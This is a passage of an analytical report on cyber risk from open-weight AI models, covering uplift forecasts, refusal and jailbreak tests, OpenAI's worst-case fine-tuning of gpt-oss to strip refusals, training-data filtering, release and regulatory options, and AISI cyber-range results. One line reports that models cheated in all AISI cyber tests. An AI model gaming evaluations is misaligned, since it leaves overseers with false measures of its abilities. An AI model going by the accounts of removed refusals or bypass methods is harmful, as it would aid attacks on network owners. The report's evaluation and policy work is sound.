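| Researching targets | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Deceiving people and getting passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Making malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
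| Moving through a network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Extracting data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The analysts expected AI to help less-skilled attackers most in deceiving people, because a language model removes the spelling and grammar mistakes that give fraudulent emails away. They expected the most capable states to be best placed to use AI for advanced attacks, partly because some may hold enough malware to train a specialised model. These predictions were about AI in general, and the analysts made no separate estimate for open-weight models.

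The grades for moving through a network now look too low, given how much a DeepSeek model helped people find security problems on an internal network in the trial by Yu and colleagues. The participants had some relevant experience, so the result doesn't show that a complete novice would do as well.

In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC judged that only highly capable states had the money, data and expertise to use AI's full potential in advanced cyber operations in the near term. It said most other groups would almost certainly use or adapt commercial and open-source models. It also judged that the release of capable open models probably made it easier to build similar models and specialised tools, for defence as well as attack.

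In the same forecast, analysts considered it highly likely that skilled criminals would find ways round the safeguards on AI models and sell the resulting tools as a service. Novice criminals, hackers for hire and hacktivists would then become more capable, though from a low base, mostly at gathering information and disrupting easy targets. The analysts were almost certain that companies selling hacking tools would add AI to their products.

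They thought that advanced attacks were unlikely to be fully automated by 2027 and would still need skilled people. That forecast has become harder to rely on since closed models solved the hacking challenges in RAND's second study by themselves. But the challenges were simpler than an advanced attack on a defended organisation, so the results don't refute the forecast.

### The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

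On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint warning to business leaders. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), they said that AI was making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated and was lowering barriers for malicious actors. They expected the most advanced models to exceed what the industry anticipated and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

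They acknowledged that their advice was familiar. They asked organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, restrict who can reach critical systems and rehearse their response to a breach. They also urged defenders to use AI themselves.

Uren took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users, and he pointed to open-weight models as the reason. His reading is plausible, but the agencies did not mention open-weight models or distinguish between types of attacker, and their advice would be just as sensible if every attacker used a closed model. Uren also argued that governments should spend less effort on guardrails and more on securing their systems.

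### Attackers who fit more than one type

When a government pays a criminal group to steal documents, the group still has criminals' skills and wants money, but the government may give it time, undisclosed software flaws and protection from arrest. The NCSC's middle band allows for some of this overlap because it includes both organised crime and companies that sell to states. Zhang's separate attributes are more precise because an analyst can give the group a high grade for time and equipment without raising its grade for skill.

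How much a government contractor can do with an open-weight model depends largely on who provides the computers. A contractor that rents its own servers has the same hardware limits as other criminals. If the government lets it use a modified frontier model in a state data centre, it has a state's computing power and might use the same access for private crimes. The government's wish for secrecy may also lead the contractor to use open models when a closed one would have been enough for ordinary fraud.

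A person's budget is a poor measure of the threat they pose if they have rare knowledge or access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put disgruntled employees in the same class as crime syndicates, because a company needs about the same investment to defend against either. Such employees have far less money and expertise than a syndicate, but some, such as senior researchers, already have access to sensitive material. One of Zhang's example profiles is a radicalised graduate researcher with less than $1,000 but with scientific training, a university laboratory and several months to spend. Zhang suggests that an AI model would help this person more with planning than with facts, and that researchers should therefore test the model with trained scientists rather than novices.

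The example also shows how easily a grade can go wrong. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience of AI beyond consumer chatbots, but assigns the grade for someone who sets up and runs their own models. The difference matters for open weights because only someone who can run a model can use it without a provider. Free software has made small models fairly easy to install, so a determined graduate could probably learn to run one.

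AI blurs the line between low-skilled and skilled individuals. The Ethiopian hacker gave vague instructions and let the models work out most of the technical steps, so his attacks looked more expert than he was. An analyst who classed him as skilled based on those results would hide how much of the skill came from the models. Analysts should therefore grade attackers on what they can do before they have the model.

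When a novice buys a hacking service from a criminal group, two types of actor contribute to the same attack. The novice chooses the victim and may be careless or impatient, while the group supplies the tools and perhaps the modified model. Anyone estimating the harm would need to base the number of attempts on the number of novices, and the chance that each attempt succeeds on the group's abilities.

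## Which safeguards an open model keeps

Two safeguards can stay with a model after its developer publishes the weights. One is its trained refusals, which still stop people who run the model unaltered. The developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model is less able to help with misuse even after someone removes its refusals.

### How often open models refuse

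In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models, compared three open-weight models from DeepSeek with four American models. The American group consisted of OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. In one test, CAISI sent openly malicious requests together with a common, publicly known method of getting round refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of the requests and the American models answered 8%, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. (NIST is the standards agency that CAISI belongs to.)

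The gap is very wide, but gpt-oss, one of the American models, is also open-weight, so the gap is not between open and closed models. The 8% is for the American group as a whole, and if it is a plain average of the four models, the rate for gpt-oss alone could be as high as 32%. However, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives a range of 5 to 12% for the American models, which suggests that none of them did much worse than the rest. It is therefore probable that an open model can refuse about as firmly as a closed one when it is released, and that DeepSeek's poor result had more to do with how the company trained its models than with publishing them.

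The exact figures warrant caution. The White House had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary used the results to argue against relying on foreign AI. CAISI itself said its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", as MeriTalk reported. An answer to a malicious request may also be wrong or useless.

GLM-5.2, a later Chinese model, did better. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), researchers wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. They sent each request as written, then again using whichever of 30 public bypass methods worked best against the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the bypass tended to make its answers less detailed. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison, but much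 more often than the American ones.

CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that each required many steps to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and the model refused none of them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar result from SaferAI, the group behind the cyber risk models. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

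The findings that GLM-5.2 refused most requests and that it refused none can both be right, because the requests were different. CAISI's 30 requests stated a criminal purpose, whereas its ten longer tasks were technical exercises of a kind that defenders also carry out. SaferAI's tasks were probably more like the exercises. GLM-5.2 seems to refuse when a request reveals bad intentions and to help when only the activity is risky. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a later model from Moonshot, also refused none of the hacking tasks AISI set it, as Martin reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

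Ten tasks is a small sample, since a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still get through ten without a refusal about once in eighteen tries. CAISI also tested the American models with their developers' filters in place, but GLM-5.2 with only the safeguards in its weights. This fairly reflects what users of each model encounter, though it means the difference comes partly from the service and not just from the models' training.

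All these results are for unaltered models, so CAISI treats them as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. A high refusal rate mostly protects against people who lack the skill or patience to obtain a modified model. Closed models' refusals fail too. According to The Next Web, the research group FAR.AI found hundreds of ways to bypass refusals in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each method worked on many kinds of request.

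### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers altered the model themselves to estimate how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) noted in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused requests, which leaves out what an attacker could do by altering it. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from nothing. This describes a rich criminal group or a state rather than a low-skilled individual.

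The team first made a copy of gpt-oss that almost never refused requests, and found that it could keep its general abilities. They then trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety policy also covers AI that improves itself, but the team left this out because they judged gpt-oss to be far from a dangerous level in that area.

The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the altered gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was presumably below that level too. The researchers also compared it with the best open-weight models of the time, to see how much the release would add to what attackers could already download.

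| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared with gpt-oss | o3, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking | o3 only |
| Effect of altering gpt-oss | Large on some tests | Slight |
| Altered gpt-oss against o3 | One point ahead on one in-house test, behind on the other three | Never ahead |
| Altered gpt-oss against open models | Generally the best, often by little | Not compared |

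In biology, much of the improvement came from removing refusals. The released model scored zero on a test of long written answers because it declined to answer, while an altered copy scored higher than human experts. The altered copy was still much worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four further tests. On average, the altered model performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

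The released gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and the extra training hardly improved its results. On simulated networks, every model failed every task unless the researchers gave it hints. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws in private might manage that many attempts, but that many on a live network would probably attract attention.

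Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase what open models could do in biology but would not add much overall. OpenAI gave this as one of its reasons for publishing the weights.

The conclusion depends partly on the baseline. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals to represent an attacker who had got past its guardrails. If those guardrails stopped most attackers in practice, the comparison with o3 understates how much gpt-oss added to the risk. The team altered gpt-oss but not the other open models, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already get from those models and overstated the risk gpt-oss added to them.

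The study may also have underestimated what the model could do, because Wallace and colleagues had little specialised training data and gave the model fairly simple tools. Some of their results were too noisy to separate one model from another. OpenAI was judging its own product, although SecureBio's involvement somewhat reduces the risk that the tests were chosen to give a favourable result.

The study is weak evidence about explosives or chemical weapons. OpenAI's policy puts biological and chemical dangers in one category, and the researchers included some chemistry in the training material, but all the tests they reported in this category were about biology.

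Other models soon overtook gpt-oss and the models in the comparison. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, beat gpt-oss on seven of the eight tests in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. By July 2026 CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February of that year. The marginal risk of gpt-oss has presumably fallen as better open models have appeared, but a developer can't use the 2025 result to justify releasing a stronger model. Wallace and colleagues shared the "boiling frog" worry that a series of small steps could add up to a large risk.

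### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Trained refusals change how a model responds but leave its knowledge in the weights, which is why an altered gpt-oss could answer questions that the released version had declined. If the developer removes documents on a dangerous subject before training, someone who later removes the refusals gets a model that will answer but hasn't learned from those documents. The attacker then has to find the missing material elsewhere and judge whether it is correct, which is hardest for the people who most need a model's help.

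OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of text from several ordinary biology collections. To test the effect of the halving, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. The two did about equally well on biology, so halving the ordinary material seems to have had little effect, though the models differed in other ways. The comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of removing the most hazardous documents.

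Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks and cybersecurity from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and from the practice environments in which the model learned by trial and error, but kept general programming. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, and a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5%, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

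On those figures, filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor, so the precautions limited the gain in hacking ability but didn't prevent it. One likely reason is that exploiting software requires many of the programming skills that Moonshot wanted to keep.

Another reason may be that K3.1 Pro was built from an existing model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text. If Moonshot filtered only the data it added at this stage, K3.1 Pro kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking.

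Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That aim allows an open model to match the leading closed ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) later found that, on simulated networks, Moonshot's model performed about as well as a closed model from June 2026.

Moonshot wrote the test, ran it and chose what to report. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, two days after the announcement, that nobody outside the company could check the numbers until the weights came out. An unpublished test can still show the direction and rough size of an effect if the company gave both versions the same tasks and the same computing budget. But outsiders can't tell how dangerous a score of 81% is, because they don't know how hard the tasks were. The reported comparison also doesn't show whether an attacker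 could restore the lost ability with further training.

Because Moonshot published the weights, outsiders can measure K3.1 Pro, but they would also need the unfiltered version to repeat the comparison. Publishing that version would defeat the purpose of the filtering. Moonshot could instead give a government laboratory private access to both versions, so that the laboratory could independently confirm the effect.

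### Independent testing before release

Governments have begun to test some open-weight models before the weights are public. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), before Moonshot released the model's weights. They found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations, TechInformed reported.

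Like Z.ai's two-week delay, a test at this stage can warn defenders and give the developer a last chance to make changes. The argument against relying on it is that a bad result need not stop the release, as Kimi K3's case illustrates. Testers may also get too little access. Because of how they had to access Kimi K3, AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests and based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on a single benchmark.

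A more serious weakness is that testing the finished product does not measure the danger from a modified model. CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusals in place during its assessment. An outside tester would need the weights, specialised staff and a great deal of computing power to do what OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A Chinese company might reasonably hesitate to give unreleased weights to the American or British government, and a small developer might struggle with the cost and delay. Even a thorough test would miss abilities that appear later, when others build better tools around the model.

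A developer can make its results easier to check by using a public test. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai published its model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench. Outsiders with the weights can compare their results with the company's, which they cannot do with Moonshot's private test.

### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues propose that the evidence about a model's risks should determine how open it becomes, rather than a simple choice between open and closed. A developer would publish the weights only if it had credible evidence that it could control the risks. For a more dangerous model, it might offer access through its own service, or give the weights to selected researchers and security teams. They hope to keep most of the benefits of openness while excluding people likely to cause harm.

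Under tiered release, a dangerous model might never reach the public tier, whereas Z.ai chose a two-week delay for GLM-5.3. Tiered release is therefore more protective, but it also burdens legitimate users more. Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A small hospital or a volunteer software project might not make a developer's list of trusted partners.

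Security specialists disagree about how much such users gain. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, defends openness partly from his company's experience of using GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. He says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. He told reporters that attackers and defenders don't benefit equally from the same release, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The Next Web gives both views. The disagreement is partly about speed, because a defence that works at a technology company may take years to reach a hospital.

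Tiers also depend on other developers' cooperation. As Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. If a competitor publishes an equally capable model, restricting the first one protects very little. Requiring developers to prove that they can control the risks might also amount to a ban on releasing the weights of a highly capable model, because so few safeguards survive publication. Supporters of this requirement could reply that a ban is the right result for a model whose dangers nobody can control.

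The middle tier also depends on every trusted partner keeping the weights secure, because a single leak turns limited release into full release. Admitting more partners makes the tier more useful to defenders but also makes a leak more likely.

### Duties on hosting providers

Governments could require hosting providers to filter requests, check customers' identities and keep records. These rules would cover many users of the largest models, because few people have the hardware to run those models themselves.

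Filtering software can be inexpensive. The Next Web reports that Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in ordinary language. Mistral says the model performs as well as filters seven times its size. A provider could run a filter like this alongside any developer's open model.

Filtering requests is difficult mainly because most people who ask about hacking or chemistry are not criminals. As an invented example, suppose a provider receives a million requests a day, of which 100 come from attackers. A filter that catches 90% of the attackers' requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 90 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. The provider would then have to block all of them, pay people to review them, or loosen the filter. The filter would inconvenience security researchers more than most customers,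 because their work resembles an attacker's.

Identity checks and records would also reduce customers' privacy, and attackers could avoid them by switching to a provider abroad or running a model themselves. These measures would therefore work best against careless users of the largest models and worst against organised groups, though they might still slow down an attacker who needs one of those models and has no safe place to run it.

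### US and EU rules for open models

The European Union's AI Act applies to open-weight models as well as closed ones. As adopted in 2024, it exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they publish the weights.

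In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply. Özcan and colleagues explain that it advises all developers of general-purpose models to adopt core safety measures before release. For open models, the code emphasises these measures, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model. Mistral had reportedly committed to the code, but it was uncertain how other open-weight developers would respond.

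This approach has the advantage of putting duties on developers while they still control the weights. But a developer can meet those duties and still have no influence over a modified copy. European regulators would also find it hard to keep out a model from a company with no business in Europe.

The United States has relied mainly on voluntary measures. President Biden's executive order of 2023 set safety standards and reporting requirements for developers of advanced AI, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. According to Özcan and colleagues, no enforceable federal framework dealt specifically with open-weight models as of July 2025. NIST publishes voluntary guidelines on managing AI risks.

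The White House has since introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk. The Next Web reports that it does not cover open models so far. One practical argument for treating the two differently is that CAISI can download an open model and test it without the developer's permission, as it did with GLM-5.2. But by then everyone else can download it too, so officials learn of a danger too late to prevent the release.

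Opponents of stricter American rules can point out that most leading open models are Chinese. A law that stopped American companies from publishing weights would leave those models online and might push more users towards them. This argument is strong against a ban that covers only American developers, but weaker against duties on American hosting providers, because those duties would also apply to Chinese models running on their machines.

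China's decisions may therefore affect the supply of open models more than US or EU rules do. Its existing AI rules focus on political content and social stability, but in October 2026 the government proposed export controls aimed at hacking. AsiaOne reports that the draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. If officials treated publishing a model's weights as an export, Chinese developers might have to keep their most capable hacking models within China or remove more of their hacking abilities before release. Both defenders and attackers abroad would then lose access to those models.

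## How well open models attack computer systems in tests

The fullest public evidence on how well open-weight models can hack comes from AISI, which has tested the hacking ability of leading models since 2023. It gives them short problems that each require a particular skill, and has them attack cyber ranges, where a model must work its way through a whole simulated network.

### How AISI tests a model

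AISI has 96 short tasks and uses 70 of them to compare new models with older ones. It rates each task's difficulty by the experience a person would usually need to solve it.

| Level | Experience a person would usually need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
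| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

A model gets five attempts at each task, each limited to 2.5 million tokens, and its score is the average success rate. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million and used all 96 tasks, the open models still matched the same closed models, so the lower limit doesn't seem to have skewed the comparison.

A good score on short tasks shows that a model has certain skills, but an attacker has to use many skills in succession, often for hours. Cyber ranges test whether a model can do that. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack on this network.

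AISI divides that attack into 32 steps and counts how many the model completes within 100 million tokens. The steps fall into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The count is only a rough measure of progress because, as TechInformed points out, the later steps take longer and require more specialised knowledge. A model that reaches step 16 has probably done much less than half of the work.

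Scores also depend on the software around the model. A language model produces only text, so testers connect it to a program that carries out its commands and returns the results. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best of these programs in late 2024 raised models' average success on a test of ordinary software engineering by almost 40% compared with a basic one. Someone can therefore get better results from the same model by building a better program.

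### The capability gap up to July 2026

AISI estimates the capability gap between open and closed models by counting the months between an open model's release and the release of the closed models whose scores it matches. Its internal tests gave a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

How far open models appear to lag behind closed ones can depend heavily on the test, as CAISI's scores for 2025 models show. On Cybench, a public collection of hacking challenges, the original DeepSeek R1, released in January, scored 16.7 and gpt-oss, released in August, scored 49.5. Opus 4, a closed model released less than three months before gpt-oss, scored 46.9. On CVE-Bench, which uses publicly known flaws in real software, gpt-oss scored only 42.2 and Opus 4 scored 66.7.

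In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of how far leading open models trailed closed ones, putting the gap at four to seven months. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it.

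That range describes GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek's V4-Pro. In the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when new. V4-Pro's gap on long attacks was therefore more than seven months. AISI gives the simulated network results less weight than the short task results because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

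GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. The step count doesn't show why, but the model may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or been unable to keep following a long plan. Better software or a competent human partner could probably help more with planning than with a missing skill.

A gap in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability, because closed models don't improve at a steady rate. GLM-5.2 matched February's closed models in June 2026, but in April Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would make similar jumps.

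### What the open models cost to use

The open models were much cheaper than the closed ones they matched. AISI calculated the following costs from the developers' advertised prices.

| | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run on a cyber range, 100 million tokens | $46 | $85 | $1.19 | $85 |
| One short task | $6.12 | $15.17 | $0.28 | $12.50 |

The cost figures for short tasks include only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so they compare the price of the same result. GLM-5.2 cost about two-fifths as much as Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost about one forty-fifth as much as Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open models through other companies, so the real costs may differ.

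The figures for the cyber range are easier to misread, because they show the price of tokens, not of successful attacks. Someone could run V4-Pro about seventy times for the price of one Opus run. If V4-Pro had a small chance of completing an attack each time, repeated runs would be a cheap way for a patient attacker to succeed, but if it lacked a skill the attack required, all seventy would probably fail at the same point.

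### Kimi K3, July 2026

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 just before Moonshot published its weights. One of their tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

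Those percentages understate the gap between Kimi K3 and the leading models, because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress. At the final stage, the attacker can run any code on the target. According to NIST, the leading models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 never reached it. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this, since a model with a 10% chance of reaching the final stage on each flaw would fail on all 41 in only about one of every 75 runs of the benchmark.

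On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the most capable American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten runs. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, vulnerable and weakly defended company network by itself if someone gave it access to the network and told it to attack.

Kimi K3's single success came only about three months after the first by any model. No model had completed the range before the spring, when Mythos Preview did so in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). By July, the best closed models were succeeding in six or seven runs out of ten, which made them much more reliable than Kimi K3.

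AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' filters to measure the models' full ability. Ordinary customers of those models would have had more requests blocked.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026

On 8 December 2026, AISI published a comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, a closed model released in June. Moonshot had launched K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November. By then several models could complete The Last Ones, so AISI used three new ranges with stronger security. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the most detailed account.

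| Range | Security | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Antivirus and other basic protections; the model starts inside the network | 3 of 10 complete; average step 20 of 23 | 2 of 10 complete; average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Tighter protections; the model starts outside with no password | 1 of 10 complete | None complete; best run reached step 21 |
| Zero Energy | No known weakness and no planned route for an attacker | None of 12 complete | None of 12 complete |

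Both models worked with the same software and tools. AISI disabled Mythos 5's safeguards but used the open model, K3.1 Pro, as released, and it still did not refuse any requests. K3.1 Pro achieved its results even though Moonshot had removed hacking material from its later training.

An attacker would find K3.1 Pro's abilities easier to use than the table suggests. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5 and blocks dangerous requests, as Martin notes, so few attackers could get the performance that AISI measured for that model, whereas anyone can get K3.1 Pro's measured performance.

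Each successful run with K3.1 Pro cost about $42, but an attacker would have to pay for failed runs too. If a failed run also costs $42, each success would cost $140 at a success rate of three in ten, and $420 at one in ten. Failed runs may cost more, since the model could continue until it used up its budget of 200 million tokens. Even so, a ransomware group would regard a few hundred dollars as trivial. The $42 figure is for hosted access, and running such a large model privately costs far more.

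Faisal puts the delay between Mythos 5 and K3.1 Pro at about four and a half months. For people who wanted their own copy of K3.1 Pro, the delay was roughly five months, because they had to wait until November. AISI concluded that the capability gap had broadly held since July. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks. An open model that matches Mythos 5 has therefore probably caught up with most of the jump that closed models made in April, at least in attacks on networks. AISI did not repeat tests of turning a software flaw into a working attack, the kind on which Kimi K3 had been weakest.

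Closed models had moved further ahead. A week before the K3.1 Pro results, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled, had broken into the hardest range in every completed run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Britain's NCSC expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027.

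### Why three successes don't beat two

K3.1 Pro completed Doing Life in three of its ten runs and Mythos 5 in two of its ten, but this is no reason to think that K3.1 Pro is better. If two equally good models had five successes between them in those twenty runs, they would split them three to two, the closest split possible, about 70% of the time.

Ten runs are also too few to estimate each model's own success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and about 3% to 56% for two. The standard method used here produces intervals that contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

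If the true rates really were 30% and 20%, a tester who wanted an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 290 runs of each model:

runs per model ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

In this formula, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. At $42 each, K3.1 Pro's 290 runs would cost about $12,000. A government laboratory could afford that, although each run also takes time.

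The best closed model in the July comparison completed The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts, while Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten. Even samples this small can reveal such a large difference, because two equally good models would split eight successes at least that unevenly only about 2% of the time.

The failures on Zero Energy are also less conclusive than they look, because a model with a one-in-five chance of success on each run would still fail twelve times in a row about 7% of the time. AISI can be fairly confident that neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 breaks into that network often, but it cannot conclude from twelve runs that they never would.

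### How the ranges differ from real networks

No security team defends AISI's ranges by investigating suspicious activity or disconnecting infected machines, and a model can set off alarms without consequence. A real intruder who set off an alarm might lose access within minutes. In its December results, AISI wrote that the two Doing Life ranges don't necessarily show that a model "could compromise a well-defended network".

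AISI also built The Last Ones and both Doing Life ranges with at least one route through each. A real attacker doesn't know in advance whether a route exists. None of the new ranges includes cloud services, which many companies depend on. On The Last Ones and the basic version of Doing Life, the model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain.

Some models also cheat. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its tests of cyber capability. If a model scores points without doing the intended work, its score overstates its hacking ability.

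Other features of the tests make open models look weaker than they could be. In July AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, and it thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. It tested the models without further training, whereas OpenAI trained gpt-oss for hacking when it studied the worst case. A state or a rich criminal group could do the same with a newer model. A patient attacker could also let the model use more tokens than AISI did.

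It is hard to say which of these errors is larger. For a badly maintained network that nobody monitors, the ranges may be fairly realistic and the scores may even be too low. For a bank with a security team on duty all night, the lack of defenders in the tests probably matters most. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that tests with active defenders would be much more complex and expensive, and that the results would depend on how good the defenders were.

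### Controlled trials with people

At least one controlled trial, by Yu and colleagues, has measured how much an open-weight model helps people attack computer systems. A DeepSeek model raised the share of people who found a security problem on the internal network by 50 percentage points. If the model had made no difference, a gap that wide would appear by chance only about three times in a thousand, according to a simple calculation that ignores that participants were matched in pairs. The result is hard to dismiss despite the small groups, but it doesn't cover complete novices.

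In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta studied its own open-weight model, Llama 3 405B, with 62 employee volunteers. Half were experts in attacking computer systems, and half were technical staff without that expertise. Everyone spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with both the search engine and the model. This design is weaker than a controlled trial because everyone used the model second. Practice could have made them faster in the second hour, or tiredness slower, and one challenge may have been harder than the other. Llama 3 405B is also far behind the open models of 2026.

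RAND's trial, the largest of these studies, used only closed models. Aguirre and colleagues found that novices gained most on the first questions of each challenge. They think the AI taught beginners some basics and motivated them to continue. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not statistically significant.

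None of these trials tested complete novices using a leading open model from 2026, so the evidence for what novices could now do is indirect. Most of it comes from tests of models working alone.

### What a novice can delegate

In RAND's trial, a novice asked a chatbot for advice and then had to carry it out. An AI agent carries out the work itself, so the novice's lack of skill matters less. When Sperisen and colleagues gave RAND's challenges to agents, the agents needed human help only with programs that had stopped responding. Unskilled hackers used to depend on attack programs that more skilled people had written, but the agents could write and run such programs on request.

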